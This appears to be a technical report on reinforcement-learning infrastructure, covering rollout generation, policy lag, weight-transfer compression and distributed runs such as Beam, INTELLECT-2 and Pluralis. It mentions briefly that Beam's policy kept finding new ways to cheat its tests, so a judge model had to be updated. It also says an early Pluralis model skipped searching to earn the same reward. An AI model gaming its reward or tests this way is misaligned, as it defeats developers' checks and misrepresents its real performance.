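Failures also disrupted generation less than pretraining. During 21.9 days of pretraining on 6,144 chips, Reflection recovered the job 103 times. A restart typically took about an hour, mostly to return to full speed. Failures in the generator usually required only local repairs. When several racks failed at once during reinforcement learning, the system lost about 7% of the groups in one batch. A failure in the trainer or the control software still meant restarting the whole job from a saved copy.

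The trainer and the core of the generator used racks joined by a fast network, so the run does not test generation over long distances. The sandboxes, however, were spread across more than 20 clusters, four regions and two cloud providers.

### Whether more rollouts made Beam better

Beam's scores on tests outside its training tasks rose steadily, and Reflection reports no sign of a plateau. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the model solved 35% of tasks in one attempt when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end. On BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, its score rose from 50.1% when the run was 27% complete to 57.9% when it was 83% complete, before the model had trained on any search tasks. This transfer is some evidence against Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills developers choose to train.

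The scores do not show how much of the improvement came from additional rollouts. The mix of tasks changed five times, and Reflection introduced harder software engineering tasks 83% of the way through the run, between the two DeepSWE measurements. Some of the last six points could come from the new tasks rather than from additional rollouts. To separate the effects, Reflection would have needed a second run with either the same tasks and fewer rollouts or the same number of rollouts and no new tasks.

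Further gains may still require much more compute, even without a plateau. If chip use was steady, the total compute for reinforcement learning roughly tripled between the two BrowseComp measurements, for a gain of 7.8 points. If each tripling adds the same number of points, another gain of that size would require tripling the total again, to about ten weeks on the same chips. The ScaleRL experiments also showed that a curve can keep rising for a long time before its ceiling becomes visible.

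The run also needed a very large supply of tasks. Reflection collected several million and filtered them to nearly one million by removing those that were too easy, too hard or unreliable, which allowed an average of about 80 rollouts per task. A judge model checked software and command-line solutions that had passed their tests, and withdrew the reward if the policy had cheated. The policy found new ways to cheat during the run, so Reflection had to keep updating the judge's criteria for the generator to remain useful.

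### Experiments with smaller systems

Chen and colleagues ran four experiments that show what happens when the generator and trainer are poorly matched. They trained open models on software engineering tasks with between 56 and 256 chips. In all four, the trainer spent a large part of its time waiting for rollouts:

| Experiment | Trainer chips | Generator chips | Time the trainer waited | Largest possible speedup from more rollouts |
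|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, long answers | 64 | 192 | 30% | 1.4 times |
| GLM-5, tasks that were too easy | 128 | 128 | 74% | 3.8 times |
| Qwen3-235B, many sandboxes | 32, later 48 | 24 | 30 to 60% | 1.4 to 2.5 times |
| Qwen3-235B, paused and resumed rollouts | 32 | 64 | 60% | 2.5 times |

The last column is calculated. If the trainer waits for a share *w* of the time, removing the wait makes training 1 ÷ (1 − *w*) times as fast. After that, the trainer's own speed limits how fast training can go.

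#### Long answers and discarded rollouts

In the first experiment, the trainer used batches of 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 problems. The model's answers were long and varied greatly in length, so Chen and colleagues used oversampling, starting more rollouts than each batch needed and discarding the rest once enough had finished. The system discarded 60% of the rollouts, including some that had failed with errors.

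While it was working, the trainer could process 2.75 rollouts per second, but the generator delivered 1.95. If output grew in proportion to the number of chips, matching the trainer would have required about 270 generator chips instead of 192, or 4.2 for each trainer chip. The trainer reached 10.5% utilisation. With these figures, the earlier chip-ratio formula gives a generator utilisation of about 2%. This is a rough estimate, because many discarded rollouts were incomplete and the formula ignores the work of reading inputs.

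Oversampling wastes some generation to reduce waiting, which makes sense when generator chips are cheap. But like cutting off stragglers, it favours short attempts and may discard the only correct solutions to hard problems.

#### Tasks that were too easy

In the second experiment, the generator and trainer had 128 chips each. As training continued, the number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51, which made rollouts longer and increased the amount of text the generator had to process. In this run, 55% of the groups gave no training signal because every rollout in the group succeeded. The trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as the generator delivered usable ones.

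If better tasks had made all the groups usable, the same generator would have delivered 2.2 times as much training data, which would otherwise have taken about 156 more chips. The trainer would still have had to wait, because longer rollouts had also slowed generation. Average reward stayed flat during the run, so training on these problems might have achieved little even if the trainer had never had to wait for data.

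#### Sandbox limits

In the third experiment, the generator had fewer chips than the trainer, and some rollouts reached the limit of 128,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues tried to increase output by running more rollouts at once, but each one needed at least one sandbox. At 960 rollouts, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. When they reduced the number to 96, the sandboxes worked but generation became inefficient. Later stages used 256 and 360 rollouts.

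The cause was a resource limit on the researchers' account with Modal, the company that provided the sandboxes. After Modal raised the limit, the researchers confirmed that large numbers of sandboxes could run reliably. The failure shows how a shortage of ordinary computing services can leave expensive AI chips idle, but it does not show that 960 is near a technical maximum. Beam later ran far more rollouts at once.

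#### Pausing stragglers

In the fourth experiment, the system paused straggling rollouts and resumed them in later batches, which created a lag in the environment as well as in the weights. For example, a coding agent may have changed several files before the pause. When the rollout resumes with newer weights, the policy has to continue from edits it might not have made.

The sandbox also has to preserve those files until the rollout resumes. Chen and colleagues had no way to restore sandboxes that crashed during the pause, so they counted those rollouts as failures. They suspect the mismatch between new weights and old files contributed to the low success rate, but they did not compare resumed rollouts with fresh ones to test this.

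#### Why generation was slower than training

Generation is already slow because the model writes tokens one after another, and in these experiments the agents had to wait for tools as well. The generator also worked on many rollouts that never reached the trainer.

The division of chips also affects whether the trainer or the generator waits. The third experiment gave the trainer up to twice as many chips as the generator, so unsurprisingly the trainer had to wait. Memory can force this kind of division, since a trainer needs enough chips to hold the model, its gradients and other intermediate results, even if those chips then finish their work quickly. These experiments show that the trainer was faster with these tasks, batch sizes and chips, and that more or better-used generators could have sped up each run by a limited factor. They do not rule out updates being the bottleneck in other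 setups.

### A production run at Alibaba

*ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba used to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights on more than 3,000 GPUs. The system gave the generator five times as many chips as the trainer and allowed a policy lag of one version. The run lasted a week and covered mathematics and software engineering.

Even with five generator chips for each trainer chip, the trainer sometimes had to wait a long time. In every update, the longest response was at least five times the average length, and the largest number of turns was more than 40 times the average. One update took 1.5 hours. Waiting accounted for up to 62% of the time for an update, but even an unlimited supply of rollouts, which would have removed all the waiting, would have shortened the whole run by only 22%, making it about 1.3 times as fast.

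Gao and colleagues adjusted the ratio of chips and improved how the generator reused earlier text, which together made the first 25 updates 1.66 times as fast. They don't report how much each change contributed. The speedup is larger than the 1.3 times that removing the waiting would have given, but the two figures cover different parts of the run and start from different configurations.

#### When environments become the bottleneck

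In a smaller test with 32 GPUs and a model with 8 billion weights, an update took 366 seconds on average. Generation accounted for 54% of that time, training for 23% and environment setup for 15%. When some environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds, and setup took 78% of rollout time. Adding more generator chips would have barely reduced those delays.

Setup was slow because hundreds or thousands of sandboxes downloaded software at the same time. In the production run, long setup failures occurred in 7 of 60 updates. Alibaba then stored copies of the software closer to the sandboxes, which raised the success rate above 99.99% and brought nearly all setup times below a minute.

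The system also started more environments than it needed and stopped the remaining rollouts once enough had finished. In a test on mathematics tasks, this made rollout collection up to 1.62 times as fast. The speedup grew with the size and number of groups, because the system had more chances to find rollouts that finished early. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, some of the generator's work was wasted so that the trainer could continue.

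#### Matching chips to tasks

Pooled chips are often of different types. Gao and colleagues compared two Nvidia chips, the H800 and the H20. The H800 can perform almost seven times as many operations per second, but the H20 reads memory slightly faster and costs about a third as much. For the same money, six H20s generated rollouts for a mathematics task in 49 to 79% of the time that two H800s needed. But in a game with many turns, where the model had to read a lot of text, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

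They then compared three generators of about equal cost, each with the same 32-chip trainer. A mixture of 64 H800s and 24 H20s, with each task sent to the better type of chip, cut the time per update by a factor of 1.12 to 1.37 relative to H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 relative to H20s alone. Chips with little arithmetic power can therefore be useful generators for some tasks, but on tasks with a lot of input, a pool made up entirely of them can lose more time than it saves.

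The two types of chip were in separate clusters joined by a 200-gigabit connection. For a model with 32 billion weights, sending new weights to the generator and loading them would have delayed each update by 157 seconds if all other work had stopped. Gao and colleagues reduced the delay to 9.6 seconds by transferring the weights while generation continued. Messages between the generator and the environments were at most 2.7 megabytes and took 0.02 seconds on average, so the reliability of these connections mattered more than their bandwidth.

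Four GPUs reserved for a judge model, which graded the rollouts, averaged only 7.4% utilisation because finished rollouts arrived in bursts. In another test, Gao and colleagues moved the judge to a shared service and gave its reserved GPUs to the generator. The time to produce a batch of rollouts fell from 158 to 77 seconds. Most of this gain came from doubling the number of generator chips, but the developer did not have to add any chips to the cluster.

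ROLLART took about half as long per update as an improved synchronous system and was 1.31 times as fast as a reimplementation of AREAL. Gao and colleagues built the competing versions themselves, so the individual tests of task placement and data transfer are more useful than the overall ranking.

### How much computing power goes to reinforcement learning

In the best-documented cases, the share of computing power that developers use for reinforcement learning has grown greatly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 100,000 H800 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Beam's reported chip counts and durations imply a much larger share. Its pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. If all 10,500 chips ran for the full four weeks of reinforcement learning, they used about 7.1 million chip-hours, or 2.2 times as many as pretraining.

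The true ratio may be lower, because 10,500 was the maximum capacity and there were gaps between jobs. The ratio also compares chip-hours rather than operations. The standard formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for pretraining Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection does not report the utilisation of its chips during reinforcement learning. If the generator reached 5% and the trainer matched the 13.7% reached in an intermediate stage of training on long texts, reinforcement learning would have used about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That would be only slightly more than pretraining, despite taking more than twice as many chip-hours.

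Other developers also emphasise reinforcement learning but give less detail. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the model's progress partly to more efficient pretraining and partly to "a large, unified RL run". The model has 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active, and was trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of these tasks, an AI grader examined the model's approach as well as whether its program passed the tests.

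The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that the first Inkling model used more than 30 million rollouts and that most of its compute after pretraining went to reinforcement learning. Neither fact shows how much compute reinforcement learning used relative to pretraining. Rollout counts are also hard to compare between models, because one rollout may be a short answer and another may be several hours of work by an agent.

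#### What company totals include

Figures for a whole company cover many activities besides training the models it releases. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to an estimate based on the filing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between these two uses in 2025, after giving a larger share to research and development in 2024.

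Only a small part of research compute may go to the final training of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. The estimate covers one company in one year and does not divide the total between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

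A more recent figure for Anthropic also suggests that final runs are a small part of the total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At 20% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take about 62 million chip-hours on chips like Beam's. At $4 an hour, the run would cost about $250 million, less than 3% of Anthropic's compute bill for half a year. Low utilisation during generation could make such a run several times more expensive, but other research would still account for a great deal of the spending.

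This other research matters for pooled computing because much of it consists of separate jobs. A laboratory can test one new grader, training method or set of tasks at one site and another elsewhere, and the experiments do not need to exchange gradients or weights. Scattered chips could therefore help researchers find a better way to train a model, even if those chips never generate a rollout for the final run.

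## Runs that generate rollouts over the internet or between distant sites

Beam and Alibaba's system relied on fast links between trainer and generator. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, was the first large run to generate rollouts over the ordinary internet. For it, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on rollouts from volunteers' machines and updated its weights on a central cluster they controlled.

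### How INTELLECT-2 worked

The run started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and used 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. A volunteer's machine downloaded the current weights, queried a central server for the batch that still needed rollouts, generated and graded rollouts for it, and uploaded the results. Machines could join or leave at any time.

The trainer could not upload 62 GB separately to every volunteer, so Prime Intellect set up relay servers to pass on copies. The trainer cut each new version of the weights into pieces, and volunteers could download the first pieces before the relays had received the last. Each volunteer's software measured the speed and reliability of every relay and spread its requests accordingly, because the fastest relay would have been overloaded if everyone had chosen it. After the download, the software compared a checksum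 (a short code that changes if any part of a file changes) with the trainer's. A volunteer with a damaged copy moved on to the next version, because a second download would probably have arrived too late to be useful.

A transfer to all volunteers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Collecting enough checked rollouts for a batch took another 22 minutes in a trial run with shorter answers and 29 minutes in the main run. The two stages together took 36 to 43 minutes, up to twice as long as the trainer needed for one batch, and the team let rollouts be two training steps old. Each step contained eight updates, so the policy lag was about 16 updates at the start of a step and 23 at the end.

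Jaghouar and colleagues had first tested lags of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and its rewards rose as they did in synchronous training. Larger models were harder to keep stable. In trial runs, the randomness of the policy's answers fell, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. One cause was that GRPO's clipping does not cap large ratios for tokens from bad rollouts. The team capped those ratios at 4 and sharply limited the size of each gradient, which delayed the collapse but did not rule it out.

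These problems fit the collapse law from Song, Xu and colleagues' later experiments. INTELLECT-2's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ multiplied by its maximum lag gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶, twice the level at which all their Llama runs collapsed. But there were other possible causes besides lag. A tool for speeding up the training program also made models collapse, apparently because it produced one faulty piece of code. QwQ-32B was less stable than another model built on the same pretrained weights, perhaps because it had already had a lot of reinforcement learning.

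### Checking rollouts from strangers

A volunteer who wanted to get credit for less work could run a smaller model, cut answers short or choose easy problems. The main defence was TOPLOC, the fingerprint method from Prime Intellect's public data projects. Recording a fingerprint every 32 tokens slowed generation by about 1%, and a trusted checker could verify the text up to 100 times as fast as the volunteer had generated it. The check allows for small numerical differences between chips but detects a model with less precise weights.

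The checker tested a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. Since volunteers didn't know which ones it would test, they had a reason to do all the work honestly. A machine that failed a check received a penalty and had to leave the pool.

A volunteer could still get valid fingerprints by writing the text with a small model and then running the large model over it once. The checker therefore also looked at the probability the large model gave each token, because a smaller model writes too many tokens that the large one would almost never generate. To catch answers cut short, the checker accepted only those that reached the maximum length or ended with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10%. A formula based on each volunteer's address and the step number determined which problems they attempted, so nobody could pick the easy ones.

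The grades had weaker protection. Volunteers' machines ran the tests on generated programs themselves. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check on rewards, but it only requires them to lie within set bounds. Someone who generated rollouts honestly but reported false grades might have passed the checks. The acknowledgements name 18 contributors of computing power, two of whom appear to be authors, so probably few people with a strong reason to cheat have tested the checks.

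### How much the model improved

Rewards on the training problems rose substantially, but scores on separate benchmarks hardly changed:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

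The largest gain, 2.2 points on AIME 2024, is less than one problem out of 30. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little easy improvement, and they suggest using a better starting model, data or environments. They attribute the drop on IFEval to training only on mathematics and programming. The model was also supposed to learn to think for a requested number of tokens, but the runs ended before it could do this reliably.

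This explanation is plausible, since other runs have improved models much more with the same basic method. But without a run of the same recipe in one data centre, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the distance or the lag reduced the gains. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the system works, but not a reliable guide to how much capability it can add.

### Why few stored weights change in one update

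INTELLECT-2 sent volunteers a complete copy of the new weights with each update. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights in such a copy are unchanged from the previous one, even though about 99% receive a non-zero gradient at every update.

Because of rounding, a single update usually leaves the generator's copy of a weight unchanged. The trainer keeps each weight in 32 bits, but the generator usually works with a 16-bit format called BF16, which has only 128 steps between one power of two and the next. Around 0.02, for example, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a common optimiser such as Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per update, so the weight would need about 40 updates in the same direction to get from one value to the next. Larger weights have wider steps and change even less often. The trainer's 32-bit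 copy keeps all the small movements.

Miahi and Belilovsky checked this on five models from three developers, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights each. More than 98% of the stored weights stayed the same in every update they measured, and also between copies eight updates apart. A higher learning rate would change more weights, but rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made their training unstable. The low learning rates used in reinforcement learning therefore keep this saving large.

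Their method, PULSE, sends the positions and new values of the changed weights. The generator writes these values into its existing copy, which then exactly matches a full download. Because PULSE sends new values instead of differences, rounding errors cannot build up. In live runs over the public internet with 7-billion-weight models, the average transfer was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, a 130-fold reduction, and test scores in mathematics and programming rose steadily. With similar savings, INTELLECT-2's 14-minute transfer would have taken well under half a minute.

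*RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) gives the best measurement of how much distance still slows training after such savings. Its system, SparrowRL, also sends only changed weights, splits them across several connections and keeps generating rollouts during the transfer. With models of 4 billion to 14 billion weights and chips in up to four regions, it trained 2.4 to 9.5 times as fast as a system that sent full copies, and less than 9% slower than an ideal system in one data centre.

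The technique has since spread to general-purpose software. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes a version for the open training library TRL that passes the changes through ordinary online storage. This version reduced each transfer for a model with 0.6 billion weights from 1.2 GB to 20–35 MB.

### Passing weights from one generator to the next

A second way to reduce the load on the trainer's connection is to have generators pass the weights to one another. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that arranges the machines in chains. The trainer sends the new weights in pieces to the first machine in each chain, which forwards each piece to the next machine as soon as it arrives.

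Suppose the trainer can upload 600 megabits per second, each of 60 generators can download 100, and the model has 8 billion weights, or 16 GB. If the trainer sends the weights directly to all 60, each receives 10 megabits per second, and the transfer takes about three and a half hours. If the generators instead form six chains of ten, with each machine forwarding the data to the next, every machine receives the full 100 megabits per second, and the transfer takes just over 21 minutes. In a small test with nine machines, forwarding shortened the transfer from 1,830 to 1,437 seconds and eliminated a 132-second wait for the trainer. The advantage grows with the number of machines, because the transfer time stays almost constant with forwarding.

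ECHO-2 also lets the developer choose a maximum lag and calculates how many generators to rent. Let *T* be the length of a training step, *R* the number of rollouts it uses, *b* the time needed to distribute new weights and *k* the number of steps between versions. The generators must then produce at least:

**rollouts per second = *k* × *R* ÷ (*k* × *T* − *b*)**

The rule is cautious because it counts no rollouts made while new weights are on their way. The system normally sets *k* to one less than the maximum lag. For a step of 1,630 seconds and a transfer of 1,440 seconds, which are close to the measured times, the rule gives these results:

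| Maximum lag, in steps | Steps between versions | Extra generators needed because of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 3 | 42% |
| 6 | 5 | 21% |

Allowing more lag therefore reduces the number of generators needed. With an 8-billion-weight model, maximum lags of three, four and six steps kept reward and accuracy within about 5% of synchronous training, but a maximum of eleven made training unstable. ECHO-2 sends complete copies of the weights, and its developers plan to add compressed changes later. Sending a hundredth as much data would cut the transfer in this example to about 15 seconds, and almost no extra generators would be needed even at the shortest lag.

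The 8-billion-weight model reached the same accuracy for 33 to 36% less money than in a data centre, although each step took slightly longer. Song, Chen and colleagues compared eight A100 chips at $3.06 an hour with four A100s and a pool of RTX 5090 gaming cards at $0.35 an hour. The A100 price came from Google Cloud and the gaming card price from a marketplace where small providers offer spare hardware, so some of the saving comes from where they rented the chips. In a test with QwQ-32B, replacing ten H100 chips on a fast local network with 76 gaming cards on a wide-area network saved only 4.6%. Rewards rose in the same way in both runs, so the result is still useful for scattered chips.

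### Sending adapters or compressed gradients

Training with LoRA also reduces the amount of data transferred. Generators download the original model once and then need only the small set of added weights, called an adapter. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, Li, Ju and Voigt used a 139.5 MB adapter, about 4% of the full model's size.

Sending only the changes saves little more here. In one of their tests, about 61% of the adapter's stored values changed at each update, and sending the changed values with their positions saved just 16%. This is probably because their learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, so many more weights changed enough to round to a new value.

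Their own method, HiLo, sends a compressed gradient instead. Every generator keeps a copy of the optimiser and uses the gradient to calculate the new adapter. The trainer applies the same compressed gradient, so its weights match the generators'. It saves whatever the compression left out for a later update. HiLo reduced each transfer from 139.5 MB to 2.3 MB. The model solved 81.6% of logic puzzles within four attempts, compared with 83.2% when the trainer sent the whole adapter.

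With eight generators at 62.5 megabits per second each, an update took 16.1 seconds instead of 33.1. On a fast network, HiLo was slightly slower than sending the adapter because of the extra calculation. The researchers slowed the links within one cluster for these tests, so the results do not reflect the delays and lost messages of the real internet. The generators also used the same kind of chip as the trainer. Different chips might round differently, and the generators' weights could slowly drift from the trainer's. The experiments used distillation, either alone or combined with rewards for correct answers, so HiLo still needs to be tested with ordinary GRPO.

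### A run on 14 Macs

*RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi, July 2026) describes a run by the company Pluralis that used only consumer computers to generate rollouts. The rollouts came from fourteen Macs in France, Switzerland, Ireland and Canada, and a single Nvidia B200 chip trained the model. The model has 8.3 billion weights and answered biomedical questions by searching 16 million research paper abstracts.

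The Macs stored the weights in 8 bits, so a full copy took up 9 GB. An 8-bit format has even fewer possible values than BF16, and the median transfer contained only 0.55% of the weights, although each transfer covered four or more updates. The median transfer was 82 MB, 110 times smaller than the full copy. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download 82 MB in about seven seconds but needs ten or more minutes for 9 GB.

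All data passed through an online storage service, so no Mac had to accept incoming connections, which home routers usually block. Each set of changes builds on the one before, so a Mac that had missed some could not apply only the latest set. The trainer therefore saved a complete copy of every twentieth version, and a Mac that joined midway downloaded the newest complete copy and then the changes made since. Catching up this way took 124 seconds in the live run.

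Miahi deliberately ran the Macs below their maximum output in tokens per second. With 64 rollouts at once, a reference Mac finished the set in 486 seconds. With 128, it generated more tokens per second, but the set took 978 seconds. The Mac completed no more rollouts per hour, partly because it had to read more text, so the larger setting would only have made the rollouts older. Miahi's own laptop, which stayed in use during the run, handled eight at a time.

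Rollouts were typically two versions (about eight updates) old when the trainer used them. Less than half of this lag came from the Macs and the internet. The rest arose because finished rollouts waited in storage and the trainer used some of them up to three times. Reused rollouts made up about half of each batch. On three of every four updates, the trainer waited less than two seconds for data, compared with about 140 seconds of work.

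#### Differences between the Macs and the trainer

The Macs used different chips, software and number formats from the trainer, so the two computed different token probabilities even with the same weights. In a test before training, 6.5% of tokens had an importance ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2, compared with 3.1% when the generator and trainer shared a B200.

Most of these disagreements were harmless. If the Mac gives a rare token a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer gives it 0.0015, the ratio is 15, but the probabilities differ by only 0.0014. Only 0.08% of tokens differed by more than 0.2 in probability. The training method therefore ignored a token only if its probabilities differed by more than 0.2 and the update would have pushed them further apart. It weighted the other tokens by their ratios, capped at 20.

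#### What the model learned

On questions outside the training set, the share the model answered correctly in one attempt rose from 29% to 63% over 444 updates. The share it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 60% to 83%. By the end, progress had slowed to about half a percentage point for every ten versions of the weights.

In an early run, the model stopped searching and answered from memory, because that took fewer turns and earned the same reward when the answer was correct. Miahi then changed the training questions so that three quarters of them required a search, and also changed how the method weighted long answers. In the final run, the share of test questions for which the model searched rose from 22% to 83%.

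These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's, probably because the model was new to this task. They also depend on a lenient rule that accepted any final answer containing the reference answer, which could reward a model for listing several candidates. Miahi concludes that low bandwidth had no notable effect, but bases this on how rarely the trainer had to wait rather than on a comparison with a matching run in one data centre.

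### Company runs across data centres

Companies have also begun to generate rollouts for commercial models at several data centres, though they give far less detail. Cognition, which makes AI agents for programming, trained its model SWE-1.7 this way. According to LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* (2026), the model started from the open model Kimi K2.7-Code and came out on July 8, 2026. CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), a summary of a conference talk by Cognition, describes reinforcement learning on a global scale, with compressed weight updates between data centres, controls on policy lag and a design that tolerates frequent hardware failures.

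Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that SWE-1.6, an earlier model, was trained on thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips and kept improving with more training steps. This gives some idea of the size of such runs, but it does not show that SWE-1.7 used as many chips or that most of its chips were far from its trainer.

Fireworks AI sells computing services for this kind of training, and the software company Cursor used them for its programming model Composer. Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, with people from both companies, presents distributed infrastructure as part of how they built the model. Fireworks AI says in *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* that new weights reach generators around the world within a few minutes. Each generator downloads and unpacks the changes in the background, so the switch itself can take much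 less than a minute.

Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* gives an example in which a site receives a complete copy of the weights every 25 steps and only the changes in between, which are typically 3 to 5% of the full size. For a 1 TB model with changes of 4%, the site would download about 2 TB over 25 steps instead of 25 TB, and about half of that would be the complete copy. Pluralis avoided most of the traffic from complete copies by having only new or delayed machines download them. Fireworks sells an alternative to large clusters, so its title is also advertising, but independent experiments with smaller models support the basic claim about bandwidth.

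Ordinary links are practical for the largest open models only with compression. In a talk on AI Engineer's site, a Modal engineer puts the size of a Kimi-scale model with four-bit weights at 500 GB. Sending a full copy over a 10-gigabit connection would take almost seven minutes, while sending a set of changes one hundredth that size would take four seconds.

Such savings matter less inside a single cluster. vLLM (2026) reports sending Kimi K2's 16-bit weights, about 2 TB, from trainer to generator in 7.53 seconds, using 384 H100 chips. All the trainer's chips took part, each sending only the pieces that a particular generator chip needed. Distant sites can now come close to this delay only because they send much less data.

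### Attempts to distribute the trainer

In all these runs, the trainer stayed in one place. Jaghouar and colleagues describe training INTELLECT-2 on a trusted central cluster, though Song, Chen and colleagues write that the run spread its training, as well as its rollouts, over volunteers' machines. Pluralis names the single trainer as one of its system's main limitations.

Miahi and Belilovsky tried to distribute the training as well. They started with DiLoCo, a pretraining method in which several trainers work separately for a number of updates, then exchange the total change each has made and continue from a combined version. With four trainers and eight updates between exchanges, this requires an eighth as much communication as exchanging gradients after every update. But for a 7-billion-weight model, each trainer still has to send 30.5 GB per exchange.

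A version called PULSELoCo applies the rounding test to these total changes. A trainer sends a change only if it is large enough to alter the weight's BF16 value, and adds the changes it doesn't send to its next total. Only about 4 to 5% of the values passed the test, which reduced the 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. Traffic fell by a factor of about 138 compared with exchanging full gradients at every update.

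In tests on mathematics with four models of up to 7 billion weights, PULSELoCo sometimes learned more slowly at first because trainers sent small changes only after they had accumulated. By the end, its accuracy matched DiLoCo's to within the variation between repeated runs, and DiLoCo's accuracy was close to that of ordinary training for most of the models.

Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that, with 50 seconds of work between transfers, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time requires 2.6 gigabits per second between trainers but only 0.2 between a trainer and a generator. They tested the generator link in live runs over the internet, but those runs did not use PULSELoCo.

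Policy lag also limits how long the trainers can work between exchanges. The generators received new weights only after each exchange, so their rollouts became more outdated as each trainer updated its own weights. The longest stable interval found was eight updates for three of the models and four for the other. In pretraining, trainers can go much longer between exchanges because the text does not depend on the current policy.

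Distributing the trainer also does not remove the limit set by the critical batch size. The method could therefore help developers whose clusters are too small for the batch they want, but it would not let them keep benefiting from larger batches indefinitely.

### How these runs compare in size with central ones

The public runs over long distances are still much smaller than the largest central ones:

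| Run | Weights in the model | Generator | Trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Volunteers' machines | One central cluster |
| ECHO-2, largest test | 32 billion | 76 RTX 5090 cards | One central cluster |
| Pluralis | 8.3 billion | 14 Macs | One B200 chip |
| Beam | 501 billion | Up to 8,576 GB300 chips | Up to 1,920 GB300 chips |

The Pluralis trainer used about 58,000 different rollouts, while Beam's system processed more than 80 million. Miahi stopped at 14 Macs because they already produced as many rollouts as one B200 could train on, and suggests that thousands of Macs could generate rollouts for a model that fits on one Mac. But at the same ratio, a thousand Macs would need about 70 B200s for training, and a batch size or update rate that could make use of them.

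INTELLECT-2's experiments lasted two weeks, enough for about 900 training steps. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, those steps would have taken roughly 10²² operations, or about 4 × 10²² if generation used 4.5 times as many operations as training. The earlier estimate for Beam's reinforcement learning, 3.8 × 10²⁴, is about 100 to 400 times as large. Cognition's global run may have been much closer in scale to Beam's, but its public descriptions don't give the number of chips at each site.

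Memory is harder to reduce than traffic, because every site that generates rollouts has to hold the whole model. The 8.4 GB of weights in the Pluralis run fitted on a single Mac, while the 500 GB model in the Modal engineer's example would need several large, closely linked chips. Rollouts for the largest models are therefore much easier to generate on spare clusters and servers in distant data centres than on individual home computers.

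## Estimates of how much computing power could be pooled this way

Long-distance runs have so far used small pools of chips. Two Epoch AI studies, one on data centres joined by private fibre and one on the ordinary internet, estimate how large such pools could become. Both focus on pretraining, which is harder to distribute than rollouts. For rollouts, the cap described earlier on how many can usefully be in progress at once also limits the size of the pool.

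### A ten-gigawatt pretraining run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* starts from the problem that few places in the US could supply ten gigawatts to one data centre. Many gas power plants, however, run mainly at times of peak demand. Epoch AI chose 23 plants in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and worked out what it would take to build a data centre near each and connect them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

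The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about a hundred times as many as the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using them to pretrain a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites would split each batch and combine their gradients at every update, as chips in a single data centre do, so the distance between sites would slow the run without changing what the model learns.

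The delay depends on three quantities:

1. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
2. The gradients come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites would carry them in 0.19 seconds.
3. Signals would take another 0.024 seconds to travel through the fibre.

An exchange would therefore take about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the time an update takes. Even if every chip were idle during the exchanges, the run would last only about five days longer.

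A capacity of 6 petabits per second is 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost little compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches, which together come to less than 1% of the about $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The chips would cost another $150 billion.

#### How much depends on the batch size

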